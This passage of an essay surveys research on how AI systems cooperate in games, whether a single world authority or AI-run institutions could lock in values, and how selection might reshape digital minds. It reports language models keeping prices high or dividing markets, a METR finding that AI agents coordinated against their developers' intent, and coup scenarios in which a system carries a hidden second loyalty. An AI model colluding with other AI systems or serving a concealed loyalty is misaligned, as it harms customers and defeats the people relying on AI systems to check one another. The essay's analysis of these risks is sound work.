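Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was only 0.16. With so few models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

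Other models share out of habit, even when sharing leaves the group worse off. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and asked them to raise 120 between them over ten rounds. If they fell short, a catastrophe might destroy everything they had kept. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 has 20 left. That makes sense when the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent, because if nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep only 4. When the chance is 10 percent, each can expect to keep 36, so the group does better if nobody contributes.

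Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk. The researchers had originally told the models that the group "must" reach the target. When they said that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk. Several models could identify which choice paid more when asked separately, yet hardly changed their contributions. Contributing this much would look like cooperation in a dangerous situation, but it made the group poorer when the situation was safe.

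Training a model to be helpful doesn't necessarily make it a better partner either. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) compared seven small models before and after their developers taught them to follow instructions and give better answers. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several games. Showing the models the last 40 rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the untaught models and 11 points in the fully trained ones. In a public-goods game with generous returns, the untaught models contributed 60 percent of the time and the fully trained ones 42 percent. But a model that chose at random would contribute half the time, so the untaught models may have misunderstood the game rather than been more willing to cooperate.

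### Cooperation at other people's expense

AI systems can also cooperate in ways that harm others. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $10, and both charge $15. Either could win the other's customers by charging $14, but its rival would soon cut its price too, and both would earn less. If each shop expects this, they can keep the price at $15 without discussing it. The shops are cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result.

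Pricing algorithms can learn to collude on their own. Trivedi and colleagues cite *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020), which found that algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Trivedi and colleagues also report later experiments in which language models kept prices high or divided markets between them. Nobody had to design these systems to collude, and a system that was better at recognising its long-term interests might collude more successfully.

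In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many AI agents had coordinated with one another against their developer's intent. AI systems can cooperate with each other without cooperating with people, and this can be dangerous when people rely on the systems to check each other. For example, a company that uses one AI to audit another is safer if the two do not help each other.

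### From small games to superintelligence

These games are very different from negotiations between superintelligent systems. Most allow only a few possible moves, and the players can lose only points. In many of them, every player is a copy of the same model, so the results are little evidence of how it would treat players that aren't copies of it. The tests of recent models also left out the most powerful ones, because Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might plausibly run in large numbers, and Tewolde and colleagues had to limit their costs.

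Present models are also an unreliable guide to how other minds behave. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models with people. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in about 20 to 50 percent of cases, whereas each model either cooperated far more often or never did. People also tend to contribute less as a public-goods game goes on, but only one of eleven models did so.

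Failures that come from poor planning would probably become rarer as AI improved. A superintelligence should be able to work out how many fish to leave in a lake, for example. But the incentive to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma follows from the payoffs, so greater intelligence wouldn't remove it. Superintelligent players might find better ways to change the payoffs, as the newer models did with contracts, but also better ways to cheat.

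How well AI systems cooperate could depend more on their goals than on their intelligence. If both players in the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma cared about the other's points as much as their own, each would value mutual cooperation at 4, a lone defection at 3 and mutual defection at 2. Each would then do better by cooperating whatever the other did, and even a fairly simple system could work this out. But an AI that faithfully served one government would care about a rival country's welfare only as much as that government did.

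## Would a single world authority end competition?

An authority strong enough to overrule every state could end wars and arms races, but it would also give people a strong new reason to compete for control of the authority itself. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls a world order with one such decision-maker at the top a singleton. The decision-maker can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government would not qualify as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

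A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It might also have no ruler. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that everyone else eventually has a selfish reason to join. If the code guided behaviour closely enough to coordinate the whole world, it would count as a singleton. A world whose advanced cultures had all come to share the same basic goals would also count.

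### Why one power might be needed

Suppose a town's ten bakeries all close on Sundays. One starts opening and takes customers from the rest, so they open too. Each bakery ends up with the same share of the trade as before, but the bakers have lost their day off. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, made this kind of trap famous among people who write about AI, naming it after a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem. In a passage quoted in *Notes From Moloch*, he writes that competitors who sacrifice something they value for an advantage prosper, while those who refuse die out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without what they sacrificed.

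States have no authority above them that can limit their competition, as a town council could by ordering all the bakeries to close on Sundays. Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a single world authority, may be able to solve some problems of this kind. His examples include arms races and a rush to colonise space that would use up resources everyone could have shared. He also hopes a singleton could prevent one state or elite from using a technological lead to seize enormous wealth, and could redirect evolution if competition favoured undesirable forms of life. Alexander hopes for what he calls a Gardener, a power that would pursue human values and protect them from competition. A single country could not do this, because it would probably lose to foreign rivals that accepted no such limits.

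The claim that only a singleton can solve these problems is partly true by definition, because Bostrom's concept covers almost any arrangement that would reliably coordinate the whole world. He could count a treaty between two superpowers as a singleton if AI systems enforced it, neither side could break it, and it controlled enough of what they did. His argument is therefore a reason to want reliable coordination, but not necessarily a world government or a ruling machine.

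### One ruling AI or many?

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations has grown from 51 founding members to 193 today, largely because empires broke up, and its members have kept most of their independence.

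AI could produce a singleton much faster if one developer gained a decisive lead, but the lead would have to be very large. If AI capabilities doubled every three months, a developer six months ahead would be four times as strong as each of its rivals, but five rivals working together would be stronger than the leader. If capabilities doubled every month, the same lead would make the developer 64 times as strong as each rival, and no realistic coalition could match it. Rivals might also steal the leader's methods, or the leader might run short of chips and electricity, which take months or years to supply.

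If a single AI ruled the world, people would have no second chance to get its goals right. With many AI systems of roughly equal power, people could learn from an early failure and build the next system better. The well-behaved systems could also contain a dangerous one, as long as attack was not much easier than defence. But competition among the systems might gradually favour those that cared least about people.

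Bostrom acknowledges a similar danger with any singleton, and says that all the eggs would be in one basket. Suppose every government has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanently tyrannical. If the world had ten equal and independent states, on average a tenth of humanity would live under tyranny, which is also the average for a singleton. But the chance that everyone would live under tyranny is one in ten billion with ten states and one in ten with a singleton. (The real difference would be smaller because tyranny can spread from one country to another, and separate states may also destroy each other in a war.)

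Separate states can also correct one another. When a country is badly run, its people can leave or copy a better one, and other states may overtake or invade it. *Earth A Status Report*, a response to Alexander on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust cure for the decay of large systems, and that a world government might decay in the same way. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. This would help if a province stagnated, but would help less if the central authority itself decayed, because no rival could replace it.

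### Could one authority run everything?

In the 1940s the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy uses. A farmer knows which corner of a field floods, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. Prices let people use what others know without learning it themselves. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, and the people who care least about coffee buy less, even if they never hear about the frost.

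Superintelligence would weaken this argument. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, point out that AI systems can already read several books in seconds and can be copied along with everything they have learned. They suggest several ways a society of superintelligent systems might organise itself. It could be a vast collective of similar agents that constantly share knowledge and cooperate closely, or a diverse population of specialists and generalists that compete in something like a market. They do not argue that either would work better.

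People would still have reasons to misreport what they know, even with fast communication. Suppose an authority has 100 units of water for two towns and divides it in proportion to the need each one reports. Both need 80. If both are honest, each gets 50, but if one instead claims to need 160, it gets about 67. An AI could detect the exaggeration by measuring the fields and pipes, but how much a family loves its garden would be harder to measure. Charging families for the water would give them a reason to be honest. A planner that could read minds would not need prices, but many people would object to giving it that ability.

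Distance would also limit central planning. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so distant settlements would need to make most decisions themselves. They could still belong to the same singleton if the systems running them had the same goals.

A singleton could govern the world without abolishing competition. Bostrom says it could contain many independent agents with very different goals, as a liberal democracy does. It might let companies compete to sell coffee and towns bid for water, while preventing anyone from using an army to settle a dispute.

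### Who decides what it wants?

Rivals who could no longer fight over territory might fight over who sets the authority's goals. The prospect of a permanent winner would make this contest unusually dangerous. Suppose control of a government is worth 1 unit a year to a political party, and the party values each year 1 percent less than the one before. A four-year term is worth about 3.9 units, while permanent control is worth 100. The party might accept an election defeat because it can try again in four years. If the defeat were permanent, the party would have much more reason to cheat or use force.

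Before a singleton formed, a country that expected its rival to gain permanent control would face the largest possible shift in power. In Fearon's account of war, such shifts give the declining side a reason to attack early. Bostrom warns that a nation could create great risks by trying to establish a singleton by force while others still had significant power, and adds that trying to prevent one can be risky too.

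The contest could continue inside whichever state was winning. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup today usually needs soldiers and police to take part or at least stand aside, so the plotters must win over many people who might refuse or inform on them. AI forces would remove this obstacle for anyone who controlled their loyalties. A president could commission an army of robots that obeyed only the president. An engineer could hide a second loyalty in a system that the government later put in control of its weapons. A company might also have a few months' exclusive use of an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking and planning.

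Loyal machines would also protect an established regime, because plotters could not win them over. The risk of a coup may therefore be highest while a government is replacing people with AI, before outsiders can check whom the new systems obey.

People would still compete under a single world authority, though perhaps less violently. If the authority were democratic, parties would campaign for votes. Under a dictator, courtiers would seek favour. Even if the authority were a machine with fixed instructions, people would argue about what those instructions meant. If its founders told it to protect human welfare, one group might want it to ban dangerous sports while another argued that taking risks is part of a good life. The machine could settle the argument by applying its own interpretation, but the losing side would then have no influence over the rule it had to live under. If the machine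 took both sides' arguments into account, they would have a reason to compete for influence over it.

### How could a regime last?

A singleton's goals can change, so gaining control of it once need not settle the future. The online post *What is lock-in?* cites a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which an AI singleton's values are locked in if they never change. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman developed the idea in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as a human would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

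Some governments fall to foreign armies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. Others fall because leaders die and their successors want something else, new technology changes what people believe, or soldiers or citizens rebel. A world authority would have no foreign enemies unless it met aliens. If it ran on AI, it would not have to replace its leaders or depend on human soldiers.

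A single world authority would still need a way to preserve what its founders wanted. With a written constitution, later judges have to guess how its drafters would have handled a new case. The founders of an AI-run institution could instead discuss thousands of cases with an AI system and store a copy of it. When the AI systems running the institution faced a difficult decision, they could start up the stored copy and consult it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

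Copies could also correct one another's mistakes by voting. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of misjudging a case, and their errors are independent. A majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. But if every copy inherited the same flaw, they would all make the same mistake and voting would not reveal it. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about keeping AI systems loyal over long periods than about storing information. They know of no convincing reason why total stability would be impossible, but cannot rule out every way the systems' values might drift.

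They also consider whether a dominant institution could afford to prevent a rebellion. Around 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain. At that price, assigning one AI system to watch each person day and night would cost $87,600 per person a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the cost would be between about $290 and $14,600. They doubt such extreme surveillance would be necessary, since the institution might only have to stop people from building very destructive weapons, founding a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

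MacAskill adds that a regime might not have to watch its citizens if it could design them. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose what these systems wanted. Future parents might also be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator who controlled these choices could fill the world with citizens who sincerely approved of the regime. MacAskill also imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer and giving every post in the army and the Politburo to a copy of himself.

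The historical evidence on how much a ruler's death matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues report Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so immortality alone would not be enough to keep one in power indefinitely.

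A regime does not need all these tools on its first day. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to secure itself for the next 20, then uses those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in the first period and halves the risk in each later period, even though each period is twice as long as the last. Its chance of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81 percent. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period, the regime would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually fall.

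Whether a single world authority would last depends on whether its risk of losing power keeps falling. A regime with superintelligent advisers might find and remove its weaknesses one after another, but it could also have a weakness that neither it nor its advisers could see. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that extreme stability is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects that last this long. He expects that an explosion in AI capabilities would make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, and that it would then try to protect its position, as rulers usually have.

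Lock-in can happen without a single world authority. MacAskill describes a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that every power can hold what it has indefinitely. The powers might never fight, but whichever was ahead when the balance of power became fixed would stay ahead.

### Why the order of events matters

If early arrangements can last for millions of years, the agreements people make before superintelligence could matter more than any they make afterwards. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists, because a group that was secure for a decade might use that time to develop the technology. He mentions the American constitution as an early choice that could last. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and built AI-run institutions on its liberal principles, the founders' choices in the eighteenth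 century might shape the distant future.

Bargaining is also easier before anyone knows who will win. Suppose four equal powers expect one of them to gain control of a future stock of 1,000 units, while the others stay at today's level of 1. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, a one-in-four chance of winning is worth 0.25 × 6.91 = 1.73 to each power. An equal share of 250 units is worth 5.52, so all four should strongly prefer to share. Once one of them has won, sharing equally would reduce its value from 6.91 to 5.52, and the other three would have little to offer in return.

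The four powers would therefore need an agreement that still bound the winner after it had won. Bostrom argues that a singleton created before a breakthrough could divide the benefits more equally than one imposed by whoever made the breakthrough. Powers with linear preferences would be harder to persuade, because they value a quarter of the stock almost exactly as much as a one in four chance of getting all of it.

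An early agreement designed to last could preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it. If a government in 1800 had been able to lock in its laws, it might have made slavery permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people could instead make society stable without choosing its final values, and then take perhaps hundreds of years to decide what they want. This would require whoever keeps society stable in the meantime not to make their own power permanent.

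### Sharing or limiting control

Control of a world authority would be a less tempting prize if it were divided. Suppose ten equal powers set up an enforcer that changes its rules only when enough of them agree. If six votes are enough, any six members can combine to take what belongs to the other four. If nine are required, such a coalition is harder to form, but any two members can stop the rest from correcting a mistake. Under either rule, members would still compete for votes and allies, as they do in existing international organisations, but they would have less reason to fear that one of them would gain everything.

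A constitution could also limit what the authority does, whoever controls it. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The technology that could keep a tyranny in power might then protect people's right to vote out their government. The drafters would have to decide who counts as a voter. If 4.5 million citizens support the government and 5.5 million oppose it, the government could win the next election by creating a little over a million digital citizens designed to agree with it. A rule against this would protect existing voters but would be unfair to digital minds that deserved a vote.

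The most modest proposal is a singleton that only prevents aggression. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that might guarantee security and perform a few other minimal tasks of government, but that people would hardly notice in daily life. People could still trade, argue, form their own communities and compete. States would have less reason to fear one another, so they might give up their armies without agreeing about religion or economics.

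Even this enforcer would have to answer contested questions, such as whether to stop a country from gaining the overwhelming lead in space industry described earlier. If it allowed such a lead, it would protect the other countries from invasion but not from losing their influence. If it intervened, it would have to decide how much of the Sun's energy or how many star systems one country could claim, which is a decision about how wealth is distributed as well as about security.

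The enforcer might not stay minimal either, because the power it needs to keep the peace would also let it rule. MacAskill notes that a world that at first committed only to a few minimal moral norms could move step by step towards a much more complete lock-in.

States could try to avoid this by giving the enforcer a fixed term, such as 20 years, that would end unless they renewed it. But a state that expected to be much weaker by then would fear what its rivals might do when the term ended, and might try to strengthen its position while the enforcer still protected it. A permanent enforcer would remove that fear, but the states would have to get its design right before they handed over their weapons.

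## Would competition return through growth and selection?

Competition would probably return if some group could grow faster than the rest, pass on whatever made it faster, and keep the others from stopping it. The group would not have to be hostile or even ambitious. This possibility is the main reason to doubt the premise that no new rivals arise. It is hardest to rule out in a multipolar world, where no common authority can limit anyone's growth.

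The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that competition would return in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a response to *Deep Utopia*. Selection requires only that some types reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits responsible. The first AI system that can copy itself and give its copies a stable design will found a lineage. If copies appear faster than they disappear, the lineage will grow exponentially. A second lineage, or a split within the first, is then enough to start evolutionary competition.

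Those who don't want to reproduce will still have to compete, because the growing population will want the same land and energy. In Schwitzgebel's example, a superintelligence that wants to turn a mountain into candy finds that ten thousand others have plans for it. More territory would only postpone the problem. Even if our descendants spread at 99.99 percent of the speed of light and captured nearly all the energy within reach, their supply would still be finite.

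Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that the contest will be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He only guesses that a world without such competition would be unstable, because a single lineage that reproduced exponentially could restart it.

### A tenth of a percentage point

Small differences in growth rates are enough for selection if they last. If two lineages start with equal resources and one grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster, the faster one will be about 10 percent larger after a century, 2.7 times as large after 1,000 years, and about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 years (e^(0.001 × 10,000) = e^10). By then, the slower lineage's share of their combined resources will have fallen from half to less than 0.005 percent.

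The slower lineage may not have shrunk at all. The ratio between the two lineages is the same whether they grow at 2 and 2.1 percent a year or at 0 and 0.1 percent. But only the second pair of rates could last 10,000 years, because growth at 2 percent would reach the physical limits described earlier long before then.

The example assumes that neither lineage reaches a physical limit, that the slower one does nothing to defend its position, and that the two never agree to restrain themselves. It also assumes that the faster lineage keeps its advantage for 10,000 years and that the slower one never learns to match it.

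How much time others would have to react depends on how much faster a newcomer grows. A newcomer that started at a millionth of everyone else's combined size and grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster would need almost 14,000 years to catch up. Software could grow much faster. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers uploads, which are computer emulations of particular human brains. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood, so their numbers might double in days or less. If a newcomer that started at the same size doubled every five days while the rest stood still, it would catch up in 100 days.

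### Is today's plenty an exception?

The last two centuries seem to count against this argument. Thomas Malthus, an economist who wrote around 1800, argued that higher incomes would lead workers to have more surviving children, whose numbers would drive wages back down. Instead, people in rich countries became much richer and had smaller families. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) calls his logic ironclad but all his premises at least slightly wrong. Malthus saw the rapid population growth that comes early in a society's shift from large families to small ones and assumed it would continue indefinitely.

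The economist Robin Hanson thinks the present is unusual. In *This is the Dream Time*, he points out that people have grown richer only because income has grown faster than population. If income doubled just once a century, in a million years it would increase by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, which seems impossible in a galaxy of 10⁷⁰ atoms. Population would have to stop growing too. It matters whether that happens because people choose to have fewer descendants while they are still rich, or because they can no longer afford more.

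Hanson expects living standards to end up near subsistence level unless strong central controls prevent it. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, but he notes that some groups, such as the Hutterite religious community, still grow much faster than the rest. Bostrom, who uses the same example, says Hutterite women have nine children on average. If a community of 10,000 kept that up and every child survived and stayed, each generation would be 4.5 times as large as the last, and the ninth generation of descendants would number about 7.6 billion.

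The community's growth depends heavily on how many of its children stay. If half of each generation left and adopted ordinary habits, the community would take nearly twice as long to reach that size, and if more than seven in nine left, it would shrink. A preference for large families spreads only if enough children inherit it, through their genes or their upbringing.

Bostrom attributes the failure of Malthus's prediction to two limits on population growth. Few people want as many descendants as possible, because evolution mostly gave them a desire for sex and for raising children, which no longer produces large families now that they have birth control. Biology also slows growth, since pregnancy takes months and a child takes well over a decade to mature. Uploads would not have these biological delays, and selection could quickly make the desire for many descendants common among them. A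 welfare programme that guaranteed every new copy a minimum income would go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. Settling space would not prevent this, because exponential population growth would soon outpace even expansion at the speed of light.

A reader of Hanson's post replied that people in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them trouble, and that some future creatures may not want to reproduce. Restrictions could work, but only if they applied everywhere, because otherwise most of the future population would come from places without them. Creatures that don't want to reproduce could survive, but selection would keep shrinking their share of the population unless something protected them.

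Life near subsistence need not be miserable for a digital mind, which might have just enough computing power to run yet never feel hungry. Hanson thinks our distant descendants will be basically happy. In a 2025 interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, he still suggested that civilisation may be in its "dream time".

### What might selection remove?

Bostrom is more worried about the kind of minds that would win. He argues that nobody has good reason to be confident that evolution will keep moving in a desirable direction, though he doesn't claim that his scenarios will happen. The rise of intelligent life on Earth is only weak evidence that it will. Even if life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would still be living on one of the others.

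In the scenario Nick Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules that others can rent. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because a rented module does it better. It then rents a module for language, and finally one that makes decisions about its personal life. Some uploads prefer to think for themselves, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, but more efficient uploads outcompete them over time. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

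Outsourcing might stop well short of this if the modules were hard to connect. Suppose an upload can do a task itself at a cost of 10, and a module charges 6. The upload saves by outsourcing if translating between the two costs 3, but not if it costs 5. Bostrom accepts that abilities may have to fit together so closely that minds roughly like ours are the most efficient. He doesn't think we can count on it, because the human mind developed under restrictions that software would not have, such as the impossibility of copying a skill from one brain to another. (It is also uncertain that a society of connected modules would lack consciousness.)

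The workers in "All-Work-And-No-Fun" remain conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Love, humour, games and art were useful in the world where our ancestors competed, but they might be useless to a worker whose job is to make tiny improvements in some measure of output. Workers who never wanted a break would gradually replace those who did.

Competition might preserve some of these activities as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail attracts peahens because only a healthy bird can grow one, and people may write poetry or tell jokes partly to display their intelligence. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much. Uploads would reproduce by copying and would have no mates to attract, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would learn more about its abilities than an audience would from its poems. Some displays are also wasteful, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American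 Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

The more playful minds might die out because their rivals took everything they owned. Or they might keep their property and their numbers but become a steadily smaller share of the population. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported better lives. Someone with linear preferences would find this judgement easiest to accept. Someone with satiable preferences might be content with one happy solar system, whatever happened in the rest of the galaxy, as long as it really was safe.

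### Could competition produce good values?

Selection has produced better results than these scenarios might suggest. Plankton species compete fiercely for light and nutrients in an ocean that is much the same for hundreds of miles, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is that once a species becomes common, other organisms can do well by specialising in eating or infecting it, which shrinks its advantage.

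Competition probably did a lot to produce human kindness as well. People who formed groups could defeat people who fought alone, and groups held together better if their members liked one another, remembered favours and got angry at cheats. If rivalry among our ancestors could produce friendship and a sense of fairness, rivalry among AI systems might produce values we would recognise. AI systems might even cooperate more easily than people do, because they could exchange thoughts directly, remember every past dealing and inspect each other's workings.

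Variety can survive, as it does in nature, and still leave a population worse off. In a simple example, traders meet in pairs. Two honest traders make 6 each. A cheat who meets an honest trader makes 9 and leaves the other with 3, while two cheats make only 1 each. If the more successful type spreads, cheats will multiply when they are rare and decline when they are too common, and the population will settle at 60 percent cheats. Both types survive, as the plankton do, but the average trader makes 4.2 instead of the 6 they would make if everyone were honest.

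Cooperation also developed among people who were roughly equal in strength, met repeatedly, and could gain by working together. These conditions may not last. A party stronger than all the others combined needs allies much less. People cooperate with each other on an enormous scale, but they do not bargain with the billions of animals they keep for food.

Powerful AI systems could therefore trust each other completely without including humans, who would be slow and weak partners. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful because people benefit. Few people would consider a world with companies and no people a good outcome.

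Caring about a partner is also different from finding cooperation profitable. A trader who is honest only because cheats get caught will cheat when nobody is looking, and a more intelligent trader will be better at recognising the opportunity. Humans can't work out the consequences of every theft, so they rely on simple rules against stealing and often feel bound by them even when stealing would benefit them. A superintelligence might have less use for such rules. The newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, told to maximise their own points, cooperated mainly when the experiments' rules rewarded it.

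Human evolution therefore gives some reason to think that competition can produce good values, but it is only one case, and it also produced the people judging those values. It would be reckless to rely on competition to produce good values again among minds that can copy, merge and redesign themselves.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Good values could also survive a contest that rewarded ruthless growth, because a patient agent can grow first and act on its values later. Suppose one civilisation wants to create happy lives and another wants only to expand. Both could spend thousands of years building factories, settling star systems and saving everything they produced, and the first could start creating happy lives when the expansion was over.

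People who write about AI call this strategy-stealing, after a kind of proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

Suppose a hostile AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with trustworthy AI systems control the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as powerful as the hostile AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI did. On average, each group would end up with as much as the AI, so people would keep 99 percent of the resources.

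Even a little regular spending on enjoyment could eventually leave a lineage far behind one that saves everything. If it spends a thousandth of its wealth on enjoyment every year, it grows about 0.1 percentage points more slowly, so after 10,000 years it will be only 1/22,000 as wealthy. If it instead spent nine-tenths of its wealth on enjoyment at the start and saved everything afterwards, it would still be a tenth as wealthy. People whose wants can be satisfied might find it fairly easy to compromise between enjoyment and growth, because a fixed budget for pleasure takes up a shrinking fraction of growing wealth.

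The wait would also end. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a race to settle space can't go on forever. A spacecraft could carry plans for happy lives with very little delay. If storing them slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would finish a journey of 10 billion light-years about four days behind a rival without them.

Other strategies would be harder to copy. An AI that didn't depend on living things could threaten to release a plague, and humans could not make the same threat against it. People who object to lying might refuse to imitate a successful liar. A civilisation that valued only expansion would willingly burn all of a galaxy's stars to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner, but one that wanted the stars for other uses could not do the same.

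Agreement might not prevent that kind of waste. Two civilisations that wanted the stars for some further purpose would both gain by agreeing to burn fewer of them. But a civilisation that cared only about speed would have little reason to agree, because it would lose nothing it valued when the stars were gone. The others would have to outgrow it, contain it or stop anyone from creating it.

Patience works only if an agent's values persist while it waits. A growing lineage has to keep creating successors, such as colonies or improved designs, and it may grow faster if it doesn't check that each one shares its values. Suppose a careful lineage doubles every cycle and all its successors share its values. A reckless lineage multiplies by 2.2, but some of its successors have different values. If 95 percent share the reckless lineage's values, the number that do multiplies by 2.09 each cycle and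 gains on the careful lineage. If only 85 percent do, that number multiplies by 1.87 and falls behind.

Selection might therefore favour a moderate degree of faithfulness, so that values kept drifting and competing even among superintelligent agents. This would make it harder to preserve human values unchanged through a long contest, but also less likely that a single fixed goal would take over the universe. The argument is weaker if checking takes few resources, as it probably would for simple copying. Bostrom expects that advanced societies could make copying errors negligible, but he warns that a perfect copy may still change as it learns, acquires new abilities or combines with other minds.

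### Holding growth in check

A society could try to stop dangerous lineages from arising. Bostrom thinks this would fail, because some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread. Preventing every later change would also require banning most experiments and new ways of living.

Strong defences would make it less important to grow quickly. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be, slow growers could keep what they had, though their share would shrink as faster ones took the unclaimed systems. But they would be safe only until somebody found a better way to attack, and by then their neighbours might be thousands of times larger.

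Playful minds might survive even a general war. Bostrom sees no reason why the war would set playful minds against efficient ones, so alliances would probably include both. Advanced minds might also be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. A playful mind that bargained for a place on the winning side could then be secure for good.

Taxes would be less risky than a war. Suppose outsourcers own nine-tenths of a region's wealth and playful minds own the rest. The outsourcers' wealth grows 3 percent a year and the playful minds' grows 2 percent. An annual tax of 0.1 percent on the outsourcers' wealth, paid to the playful minds, would make both grow at 2.9 percent, and their shares would stop changing. Voluntary gifts could do the same. But if a million people all want playful minds to exist in the distant future, each can reason that one contribution makes almost no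 difference, so the money may never be given.

A neighbouring region with no such tax and no playful minds would grow at 3 percent, again an advantage of 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because without one, selection would resume among the regions. He adds that a region might abandon its policy long before it fell behind, because its leaders could foresee that it would.

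The regions could avoid this through a binding agreement to adopt the same protections, which might itself amount to a singleton. No region would then fall behind by being generous. But for as long as anyone could grow, each region would have to keep checking that the others were maintaining the protections.

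## Would people with different values still conflict?

Abundance would let people with very different values live side by side if each group cared only about its own way of life. But many people care how others live, and extra wealth does little to settle those disagreements. For example, a group that wants a practice to end everywhere will not be satisfied with a planet of its own.

### Does plenty make justice unnecessary?

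The hope that wealth could end such conflicts is older than AI. In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a world in which nature gave everyone whatever they could want, without work. Property would have no purpose there, because someone whose neighbour took an apple could reach for another just as good. Hume noted that people already share air without owning it, and that where land is plentiful but water is scarce, they may own the water but not the land.

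By justice he mainly meant rules about property and promises. He thought people could also do without these rules if everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, even if goods stayed scarce. The golden age that poets describe had both abundance and goodwill, with rivers of wine and milk and people who knew no greed, ambition or cruelty.

Superintelligence might provide material abundance, but abundance alone would not change how people feel about one another. Even universal kindness might not prevent conflict. The kind people Hume imagines seem to agree about what is good for their neighbours, but kind people with different values might not. A kind person who believes that unbelievers go to hell has more reason to interfere with them than an indifferent person.

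The political philosopher John Rawls built on Hume's account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he listed the "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make rules of justice possible and necessary. Goods are moderately scarce, and people are similar enough in strength that nobody can dominate the rest. People also have different plans and religious and philosophical beliefs, so they make conflicting claims on one another. Abundance would remove only the scarcity, so a city with unlimited money would still have to decide whether to teach religion in its schools.

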